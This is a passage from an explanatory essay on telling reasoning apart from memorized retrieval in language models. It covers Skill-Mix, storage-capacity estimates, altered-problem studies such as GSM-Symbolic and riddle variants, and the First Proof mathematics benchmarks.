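| Corpus of 100 trillion tokens | no limit | 8% |
| *GPT-4's score, for comparison* | *12%* | *8%* |

The inference from five skills is therefore weak. The inference from six holds under each of these changes except a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, which is implausibly large for GPT-4, but it would also fail if several of the smaller changes were combined. Testers of newer models could restore the margin by asking for seven or eight skills, if they can still grade the answers.

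Grading is difficult. GPT-4 graded its own answers, and Yu and colleagues noticed that models tend to favour their own family. Human graders did not clearly solve this, because five language researchers disagreed with one another about as much as GPT-4 disagreed with their average. Scores also depended on the rules. With five skills, GPT-4 scored 36% at first, 24% when answers got no point for a skill they named, and 12% after the common skills were removed.

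A small amount of training can also raise the score. Zhao and colleagues trained two small models on about 14,000 texts written by GPT-4, each combining up to three skills. The models had practised skills from some categories only one at a time. On combinations of three of these skills, training raised one model's rate of full marks from 4% to 37% and the other's from 8% to 49%. The researchers conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining. A sceptic could say that they learned a writing format, and that a high score may show only that a developer included similar exercises in training. Neither interpretation implies that the models copied the particular combinations.

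How much this matters also depends on what "stochastic parrot" means. Yu and colleagues say a model goes beyond it when it correctly uses combinations of skills and topics that weren't in its training data. But *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* points out that people have used the label for several distinct claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others. A new combination of skills doesn't show that the model grasps what the words refer to or that what it writes is true. Arora told Quanta Magazine that the work is an argument for originality and doesn't address accuracy.

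### How much a model can store

Even if the corpus contained an answer, the model may have lacked the capacity to memorize it. Morris and colleagues measured this capacity by training small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (weights), on strings of random tokens, which have no pattern and can be predicted only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. The researchers calculated how many bits the trained model saved in encoding the strings, and counted those bits as memorized. As they added strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

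At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 520 tokens for each bit it can store. Arora and Goyal quote a scaling law that implies about 2.3 bits of irreducible unpredictability per token of ordinary text. At that rate, the model could store about 12 billion tokens word for word, less than a thousandth of its training data.

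This limit does little to rule out memorization of any particular benchmark. A thousand solutions of 200 tokens each would take up about half a million bits, or 0.002% of the model's capacity. The limit is useful when the set of possible answers is enormous. There are about 4 billion products of two five-digit numbers, ignoring order, and a corpus of 10¹⁴ tokens could contain them all. Storing them as separate ten-digit answers would take 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits, more than four times the model's capacity. If the model gets most of them right, it must be calculating at least some of them.

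That conclusion needs an upper limit on capacity, but Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Other estimates differ widely. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.8 bits per parameter, using a similar method on random labels. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies, models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit after 100 times.

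In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) question whether there is a fixed rate. They attribute earlier estimates to too little training and tuning. In their tests, on up to 49,920 random facts, the number of facts a one-layer model could memorize grew exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. This doesn't mean that a slightly wider model could store the whole web, because the width leaves out the table that holds one such list for every token in the vocabulary, and the vocabulary in these experiments grew with the number of facts.

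A parameter stored in 16 bits cannot hold more than 16 bits of information, whatever the training method. The model with 8 billion parameters can therefore hold at most 1.3 × 10¹¹ bits. The five-digit products would fill almost exactly that much, so under this limit the argument that the model could not have memorized them all is no longer safe. The argument is safe for six-digit numbers, whose products would fill more than a hundred times as much.

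For most leading models, outsiders don't know the number of parameters either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) proposes estimating it from how many facts a model can recall. But that estimate depends on how many facts fit into a parameter, and an error in that figure would carry over into any storage limit based on the estimate.

### Templates and partial rules

Suppose two trains set off towards each other at the same moment from towns a distance *d* apart, at speeds *v* and *w*. They meet after a time *d*/(*v* + *w*). If all three values are random six-digit numbers, there are about 7 × 10¹⁷ versions of this problem, so a new one was almost certainly not in the training data. But a model can still solve it by recognising the wording and putting the numbers into a stored formula, which is retrieval with light adaptation. Neither the number of possible problems nor the model's capacity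 rules this out, because a formula takes up far less room than the answers it produces.

Long multiplication is less open to this objection. A model can learn the method from textbooks in its training data, but to apply it, the model still has to carry digits and use each result in the next step. Partial rules can replace some of that work, and researchers have found such heuristics inside models. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the leading digits give a good estimate of the product's first few. The middle digits depend on nearly all the digits of both numbers. A model that got ten digits of a 40-digit product from partial rules and guessed the other 30 would be right about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so a tester who accepts only exact products can rule out this strategy. Exact products are weaker evidence when the numbers are short, because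 partial rules give a larger share of the digits and leave fewer to guess.

Skill-Mix has no such safeguard against templates. Its sentence limit forces at least two skills into one sentence, but a model can still give each skill its own clause and join the clauses with commas. In GPT-4's answer about duelling, only the metaphor and the physics share a sentence, and the remaining two skills follow one after the other.

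A small change to the train problem would be more informative than another set of random numbers. If the second train leaves an hour later, the formula *d*/(*v* + *w*) gives the wrong answer.

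## Tests that alter familiar problems

In an altered-problem test, the tester takes a problem that a model has probably seen in training, changes it, and compares the model's answers to the two versions. In a familiar problem about two trains, for example, the tester might have the second train leave an hour late. The test works even when the training data is secret, because only the change has to be new.

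A change to a problem may affect only its wording, or it may affect the meaning so that a different answer becomes correct. In an old riddle, a prisoner has to leave through one of three doors. The first leads to a fire, the second to an assassin, and the third to a lion that has not eaten for three years. The third door is safe because the lion has starved to death.

| What the tester changes | If the model retrieves | If the model reasons |
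|---|---|---|
| Only the wording: the doors become hatches, the assassin a hired killer, and the lion had its last meal three years ago | It may no longer recognise the riddle and pick a wrong hatch | It still picks the third, which is correct |
| The meaning: the first room is now empty, and the lion last ate three days ago | It still picks the third, which is now wrong | It picks the first, which is correct |

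A correct answer to the reworded riddle does little to rule out retrieval, since a model may have stored the riddle's content rather than its exact words. It is much more informative when a model sends the prisoner to a hungry lion even though the first room is empty, because it's hard to see where that answer could come from except the old riddle. But most studies report only how far scores fall, and scores can fall for many reasons.

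### Unusual rules and rare tasks

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks to make what they called counterfactual tasks. For instance, 23 + 37 is 61 in base nine, which has only the digits 0 to 8, so a model that answers 60 has fallen back on ordinary arithmetic. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), the researchers used 11 tasks and tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. The models did much worse under the unusual rules, though in most cases still better than chance.

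A model might also fail because it has misunderstood the new rule. The researchers therefore added a comprehension check, a simple question about the rule. For base nine, one could ask which number comes after 8 (10). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still lost accuracy on the tasks. That makes misunderstanding an unlikely explanation, but lack of practice remains a possible one. Someone who has only added in base ten will also make more mistakes in base nine, but those mistakes wouldn't show that they had memorized all their earlier sums.

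In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues worked out in advance where a system trained to predict the next word should fail. It should do better when the task, input or answer is common in public text, even if that makes the task no easier in principle. A shift cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Shifts of 13 places are common online because internet users have long used them to hide spoilers. Anyone who can apply the rule for 13 places can also apply it for 12, but a model that relies on its training text should do better with 13. It should also decode a message better if the message is a likely sequence of words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely messages and only 13% of unlikely ones.

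These were risky predictions in Popper's sense, because they would have failed if GPT-4 had simply applied the rule. Outsiders could make them without seeing the secret training data, since public text gives a fair idea of which tasks are common. The results show that frequency affects accuracy, but not that GPT-4 had no grasp of the rule, because guessing would not decode 13% of unlikely messages. McCoy and colleagues call it remarkable that a next-word predictor can decode such ciphers at all.

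### New names and numbers

The best-known altered-problem test uses school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 test questions from GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 word problems, and turned them into templates. They filled each template with new names and numbers in 50 ways, which gave 5,000 new questions. The new numbers change the correct answer but not the steps that lead to it. A model that had stored those steps as a formula could therefore pass, as it could with the original train problem.

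The researchers, most of them at Apple, tested 25 models. In a separate version of the test, called No-Op, they also added a detail that should not affect the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models, weaker ones first.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Added irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
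| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

When the names and numbers were changed, the two weakest models in the table lost about 12 points, GPT-4o lost almost nothing, and o1-mini improved, so "collapse" overstates the effect. Most of the losses came from changing the numbers, since scores stayed close to the originals when only the names changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues nevertheless hypothesised that current models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

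Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected to the Apple team's statistics. The team had found it noteworthy that a model's score varied across the 50 sets of 100 questions. But if a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. The score on the original questions is just as uncertain. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%, which includes its score of 82.1% on the new versions.

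They also noticed that the new numbers could be larger. One original question is about 62 toys, but its template allows any total between 100 and 500. They used Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on plain addition to estimate that it would get all three calculations in this question right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the originals, and 82.1% of the time with numbers from the template. If other templates are similar, arithmetic errors could explain most of the model's loss of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated drop was less than one point.

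In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the numbers stay within a range that the models handle well. Gemma2-9B, for example, got 98.9% of its calculations right on the original questions and 98.3% on the new ones. Over four calculations, that 0.6-point difference grows to about two points. They also rejected the comparison with a biased coin. In their view, anyone who has really understood a question will answer it correctly every time, whatever the names in it, so any variation counts against reasoning. This is a very demanding standard, and they concede that people vary a little too. They also concede that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

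In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open-weight models, using a statistical method that allows some templates to be harder than others. Performance changed significantly for only eight models. The researchers confirmed that the new questions contain larger numbers, and when they allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. Phi-2 no longer did worse on the new questions when they asked it to write a short program instead of doing the sums itself, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. There were only two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, for which they found no better explanation than patterns learned from the training data.

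A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, especially when there are only 100 original questions to compare with. In the Apple team's results, 22 of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, which looks like more than chance. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, and if those were slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would have scored lower on the new ones.

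### Irrelevant details

The larger drops came from the added details. In one No-Op question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3.5-mini's score collapsed from 82% to 22%, and even GPT-4o's fell by about 32 points.

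Whether this is evidence against reasoning depends on how a sensible reader would take the question. People generally assume that a question mentions something for a reason, so a reader might suppose that the small kiwis don't count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this in March on two recent Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and on the older GPT-4o. Apple had not released its No-Op questions, so the rerun used 945 new ones that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added detail was irrelevant, and accepted only 117 of the questions. For example, it accepted a discount for buying more items than the customer wanted, but rejected a second price from the month before because a solver might reasonably use it.

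The models lost about as much as in the original study on the full set, but between zero and two points on the 117 accepted questions, which is indistinguishable from no loss. Progress since 2024 can't be the whole explanation, because the rerun included the GPT-4o version that was current when the Apple study came out. Ambiguous details appear to have caused most of that version's failures.

One weakness of the filter is that details GPT-5.5 easily identifies as irrelevant may simply be ones that language models in general can easily ignore. Claude Opus also screened the questions and accepted 36%, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The drop disappeared with either selection, but a panel of people would have been a better judge of what people find ambiguous.

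### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet, including the one about the lion, and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words to remove the trick. They gave both versions to nine models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 adults showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if the riddle still had a trick.

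To test whether the models had memorized the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did this almost exactly for 43% of the riddles. Across the nine models, the share of riddles a model could complete correlated at .88 with its accuracy on genuine riddles. With only nine models, such a correlation could arise because better models both remember more and solve more. Comparing individual riddles is more informative. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, which retrieval would explain but general ability would not.

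Models that had memorized riddles did not always fail the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could complete the same number of the original riddles, but Claude got 35% of the altered ones right and Gemini got 86%, even though Gemini had evidently memorized many of the originals. The researchers asked for a single answer with a one-sentence explanation and did not use any model's extended thinking mode, so the results apply to quick answers. The same models might do better if they could work through the problem first.

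Some of the altered riddles were also less clear than the one about the lion. In one original riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. But the horse could still be called Sunday, and the researchers accepted that answer as correct. When the researchers scored the answers more strictly, the models still did worse on the altered riddles.

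The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, so the people had little to retrieve. People who have an answer to retrieve make the same kind of mistake. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's.

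### New wording and missing information

If a model depends on the exact wording of a question, rewording the question should lower the model's score. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. Across six models, the average score fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B each lost almost 14 points, but GPT-4o's score rose from 58.8% to 67.7%.

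Dependence on the old wording can't explain a rise. Chance may explain part of it, because a score on 100 questions can easily shift by several points. GPT-4o also wrote the new versions, and may have made them clearer or used wording that it handles well. The other models' losses are also hard to interpret, because rewording can change a question's meaning. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original questions right, little better than guessing among four options. Such a low score from a strong model points to a fault in the testing, perhaps in how the researchers' program read its answers. A larger study, *MathRobust-LV* (2025), tested 34 models on secondary-school mathematics problems that had been reworded without changing the numbers or the answers. The smaller models lost 9 to 11%, and the stronger ones lost less.

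Testers can also remove information needed to solve a problem, so that the correct response is to say it cannot be answered. This is a form of negative control, because a model that still gives the original answer must have got the information from somewhere else. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) used 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, from which the solver must work out how to translate new ones. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two of the questions depend on it. The researchers deleted such examples and told three models to write "N/A" if they lacked the information to answer.

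The models rarely did so. On 21 of the puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored at least as well on an altered version that it had judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%. These results are only weak evidence that Gemini remembered the published answers. A deletion affects only some of a puzzle's questions, so the total can stay the same even if the model fails the affected ones. A good linguist can also sometimes guess a missing form from related words. Majmudar and Filatova don't claim to have separated memory from such guesses.

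### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Another way to alter a familiar puzzle is to make it larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The rules stay the same however many discs there are, but the shortest solution for *N* discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves.

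Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the Apple study whose results Bubeck called wrong. They compared reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, with standard models. The standard models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds' scores fell to zero on large ones. "Collapse" accurately describes the scores. To conclude that the models cannot reason about puzzles beyond a certain size, one also has to assume that every puzzle had a solution and that the models had room to write it down.

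Lawsen (2025) attacked both assumptions in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. One of the puzzles involved getting pairs of people across a river in a small boat. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had counted every failure to solve it against the models. This objection is decisive for the unsolvable versions, because anyone can check the mathematics. It doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

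Lawsen argued that the models failed the Tower of Hanoi because they ran out of tokens. An early version of the reply assumed that they write out the whole list of moves again at each step, so a limit of 64,000 tokens would stop them at six or seven discs. Readers pointed out that the models write the list only once. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs, but most of the models had failed before nine, which takes only about 5,100 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged the mistake and instead proposed that the models had stopped early because they judged the answer too long. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

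Popper objected to replacing one failed excuse with another, but the new excuse here can be tested. If the models stopped early, their lists of moves should be correct but incomplete. If they lost track of the puzzle, the lists should contain illegal moves. Even occasional slips could ruin a long answer, because a model that gets each token right with probability *p* writes *T* tokens without a mistake with probability *p*ᵀ. For nine discs, that is about 60% if *p* is 0.9999 but less than 1% if *p* is 0.999. A sudden fall in the score may therefore come from a small, constant error rate rather than from a point beyond which the model cannot work out the moves.

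Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows that the models had a correct method available, but it is poor evidence of reasoning, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and a model could have copied the program from its training data. Writing out the moves from memory is harder, but it also tests whether a model can keep going accurately for thousands of tokens. A better test would use a new puzzle with a short solution that no textbook contains.

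### What a failure or a success establishes

A failure on an altered problem refutes the claim that a model always solves problems of that kind. Before counting the failure as evidence against reasoning, the tester has to rule out other causes. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2026) proposes that a failure should count only after reviewers have checked that the change left the task intact and that the grading program read the answer correctly. In one of the paper's experiments, the program flagged 13 different prompts. Reviewers confirmed 12 as errors and traced the other to the format of a yes-or-no answer. The unsolvable river crossings would have failed such a review, and many of the No-Op questions might have failed it too.

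Even after these checks, a wrong sum may be a slip, but giving the original answer to a changed question is good evidence that the model retrieved that answer on that occasion. It does not show that the model never reasons, just as the question about Moses does not show that people never reason. One can conclude more if a model keeps giving original answers to clearly worded changed questions when it has time to work through them, and does so mainly for problems it can recite.

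Success is evidence against retrieval only if retrieval would probably have failed. A correct answer to the riddle with the hungry lion shows that the model did not just repeat the old answer. A correct answer to a GSM-Symbolic question shows less, because a stored formula would also produce it. Shallow generalization, in which a model applies a pattern from many similar problems, could explain both correct answers.

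Published tests also become easier to pass without reasoning. Apple released its GSM-Symbolic templates and questions, and Fascendini and colleagues printed all 30 altered riddles with their answers. A developer can train a model on these, or on thousands more generated from the same patterns, and outsiders who cannot see the training data won't know. Testing the genuine and altered riddles together gives some protection, because a model that had learned to take every riddle literally would fail the genuine ones. But a model trained on both versions could pass both from memory.

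A tester can alter problems in a way that nobody has published. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave one small example of why this might work. They trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 questions, each with one more clause than the original, such as an extra change in the price of a phone call. The model's score rose slightly on other questions with one extra clause but fell on questions with two.

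## Tests on problems whose solutions were never published

When a tester alters a familiar problem, critics can still dispute how much of the old solution carries over to the new one. That objection is weaker if someone solved the problem privately and never published the solution. The assumption that the solution was not in the training data then depends on what a few people did with their own files, which they can vouch for without seeing the training data.

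Research mathematicians have a steady supply of problems with unpublished solutions. On the way to a large theorem, they prove smaller statements, called lemmas, which they often don't publish until the whole paper is ready. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten such problems under the name First Proof. The project has since run two more batches, in June and October.

### February: encrypted answers and unrecorded help

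In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions on 5 February and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. Each question came from an author's own research and had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never appeared online, in a talk or in any other public forum. The authors had tested about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI, and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer they had missed.

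This did not catch all the related work that was already public. In tests by the mathematicians who wrote the problems, the models wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct, as Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The ninth problem is a variant of a theorem that its author had published in 2024. On the tenth, the model's method was faster than that of the problem's author, Tammy Kolda, who then searched the web and found the main idea in an older paper that the model had not cited. Martin Hairer, who wrote the first problem, had once posted a rough sketch of its proof on his website. One model found the sketch and quoted it as though it were a complete proof, so in that case contamination did not lead to a correct answer.

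Anyone could try the questions during that week, with any system and any amount of help. OpenAI entered an internal model that was still in training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least five of the model's ten proofs were probably correct. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked fruitful, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. Suggesting that the model retry a strategy can help a lot, because it tells the model which of its ideas an expert thinks is promising. OpenAI published simulated examples of these exchanges, but they are no substitute for the transcripts. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, told Howlett that once humans are involved, it is hard to judge how much of the work is human and how much is AI.

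### June: the organisers run the test

For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves, under rules that Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) set out in *First Proof Second Batch*. Contributors supplied problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Before any system saw the problems, each contributor also described in writing what was new in the proof, how it worked and how long it had taken to find. Contributors promised not to work for AI companies between March and September, and not to discuss the problems with any AI system except under zero data retention, which means the company running the model does not keep what users send it.

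Under that arrangement, the contributors then tried their problems on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. No model solved any of the final ten problems within the 30 minutes allowed. The organisers dropped two other candidates, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result and one because a model's search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. Gilbert, who contributed a problem and described the process in *First Proof, Second Proof*, recalls that the models did not search the web in these trials and invented some references, but that their proofs seemed more likely to be correct without web access.

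Screening makes it safer to assume that the problems are novel, but it also affects the scores. The final ten were problems that slightly weaker models had failed, so a system's score on them does not estimate how often it would prove a typical unpublished lemma. Nobody could check beforehand whether OpenAI's strongest public model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, would recognise a similar result, because OpenAI did not offer that model with zero data retention.

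Each system received the ten problems in one file and had 24 hours to return its answers, with no further interaction. The organisers ran the code on rented servers and later published the answers, code and logs. They accepted only models that the public could use, and Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that they turned down offers to test internal ones. The results are therefore not direct evidence for or against claims about unreleased models, such as the version of Astra behind OpenAI's August announcement.

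Four systems took part. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, prompted once per problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have models check one another's work. ProofCouncil, from a team at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a harness from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The third harness, from Princeton, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil lost one answer to a technical fault, which left 39 solutions. About 30 specialists graded them, two or three per solution, without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

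ProofCouncil passed six of the ten problems, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness passed five each, and the Princeton harness, whose run suffered from timeouts, passed one. Seven of the problems had a passing solution from at least one system. The line between minor and major revisions was unclear enough that Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited ProofCouncil with "six or seven".

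### An adapted proof and a new one

Problem 2 concerns the Möbius band, made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. This gets harder as the strip gets shorter. In 1977 Halpern and Weaver conjectured that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide, and Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof in 2025. For First Proof, he replaced the paper, which bends but does not stretch, with a strip divided into triangles, each distorted so that the edge on the strip's border gets shorter and the other two get longer. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit. Schwartz's theorem does not cover this case, but the idea of his proof also applies here.

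Problem 2 is thus an altered-problem test whose original is public. Schwartz wrote in advance that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand it and translate it. He thought a good graduate student who knew his proof could translate it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years.

ProofCouncil, the UCLA harness and ChatGPT all passed, and all followed Schwartz's paper. ProofCouncil adapted parts of it line by line, keeping his terms, such as "T-patterns" and "bends", and his labels B, T, D and H, but never cited him. The UCLA harness used the same four labels and cited two older papers on the subject, but not his. ChatGPT mentioned him only as background to a different part of the argument. The referees thought a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's text at once if a person had submitted it, and the episode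 fits what Mossel calls automated plagiarism.

The labels are better evidence of retrieval than the shared strategy, because two people can arrive at the same strategy if the problem requires it, but nothing in a problem requires calling its parts B, T, D and H. Retrieving the theorem was not enough to pass. The Princeton harness applied Schwartz's result directly, as though it covered the new material, and the referees rejected its answer. The other three systems had to replace each step that relied on paper not stretching with one that allowed for the distortion.

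To tell whether this was reasoning or retrieval, we have to look at each step separately. The first half of the proof shows that no strip shorter than √3 works, and its central idea came from Schwartz. Translating that idea took some reasoning, though not much by his estimate. The second half shows that strips only slightly longer than √3 do work. For this half, ProofCouncil produced a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees, while the UCLA harness and ChatGPT approximated a smooth band from the older literature. A pass on Problem 2 counts as one success, although ProofCouncil's proof combines a borrowed argument with a construction that the referees did not trace to any source.

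Problem 5 is a cleaner case. It concerns an equation for a quantity, such as the temperature along a rod, that spreads out while random noise disturbs it and an abrupt push acts wherever the quantity equals zero. The question was whether such a system can settle into more than one long-run statistical pattern. The three contributors had spent four to five weeks proving that it cannot. They wrote beforehand that the classical methods, including one based on Girsanov's theorem, fail because the push is too irregular.

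ProofCouncil made a Girsanov argument work by first proving an estimate that controls the irregular push. To prove the estimate, it used a published tool, the stochastic sewing lemma, in a different way from the contributors. One of its intermediate results was stronger than theirs. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and the organisers described it as novel.

So even a leak of the contributors' solution would not explain this proof. The ingredients were in the literature, and nobody can rule out that some obscure document combines them in the same way, but the people most likely to know of one had thought this route was closed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness failed on Problem 5, although they used the model that ProofCouncil mainly relied on. A ready-made proof in that model's training data would have been available to all three. The comparison is only suggestive,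 because retrieval can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and ProofCouncil also consulted Gemini and Claude. ProofCouncil wrote about 1.6 million tokens on this problem, compared with about 40,000 for ChatGPT, and output of that length looks more like a long search than a lookup.

The organisers noticed that systems did best on problems that resembled published results. In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Williams said that the problems the systems failed to solve tended to be further from the literature in subject or in proof ideas. Retrieval would produce that pattern, but so would reasoning, since people also find a problem easier when they know a similar one. Problem 6 was an exception to the pattern, because ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both solved it essentially without flaws. Its contributors reported that there was little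 literature on the question, that their argument differed greatly from the closest paper, and that they had spent four to five months on it. The referees said that ChatGPT's proof followed the same general strategy as the unpublished human one.

### October: higher scores from ten new problems

In the third batch, the organisers allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. A wrong proof could score below zero, which gave the systems a reason to hold back doubtful answers. Each of 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a solution counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5 on a scale that ran up to 1, which leaves room for small errors that are easy to fix. The systems again had 24 hours and one attempt at each problem. The table gives their scores and base models, taken from First Proof's *Third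 Batch Benchmark* (2026), and the range of underlying success rates compatible with each score.

| System | Main model or models | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 of 10 | 56% to 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
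| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. Siege submitted five answers, three of them correct, and withheld the other five. Humanize failed, and it ran on the only open-weight model in the test, so the strongest evidence of reasoning comes from models that are hard to inspect.

One sound proof would refute a claim that no model can prove an unpublished lemma, but ten problems are too few to measure a success rate. A system that solves 56% of such problems would get nine or more out of ten right about once in 40 tries. ProofCouncil's lead over Astra alone could also be luck, since it solved three problems that Astra missed and missed one that Astra solved. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the June and October results, because both the problems and the scoring changed. A tester would need about 140 problems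 to estimate a success rate of around 90% to within five percentage points. That many would be hard to collect because, as the organisers wrote in February, a typical mathematician might come up with and solve a few such questions a year.

First Proof (2026) reports that the referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. So at least three of Astra's seven correct proofs and two of ProofCouncil's nine lacked adequate citations. Citations alone cannot prove whether a system copied or reasoned, but they let a reader see which steps go beyond the sources. When they are missing, a specialist has to recognise the borrowing, as Schwartz could in June because the source was his own paper.

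Three of the systems, including the top two, could search the web while they worked. They could not find solutions that nobody had posted, but they could find related results, which makes it harder to tell whether an idea came from the model's training data, from a paper it had just read or from neither. The published logs help because they record what a system looked up, and the token counts give further clues. In June, ChatGPT took in about 100,000 tokens on Problem 2, far more than the question itself, so it may have been reading papers, though the text could also have been its own drafts. On Problem 6 it took in fewer than 5,000, hardly enough for a research paper.

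Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, reran the October problems with web search switched off. Their harness, built on Astra, produced proofs that its own verifier accepted for nine of the ten problems, which suggests that live search was not essential. But the verifier was a language model, and no expert has graded the proofs. The researchers also gave the system more time on two problems. Since the human solutions were public by then, the rerun depends on the new assumption that Astra had not been trained on them in the meantime.

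### Leaks through chat logs

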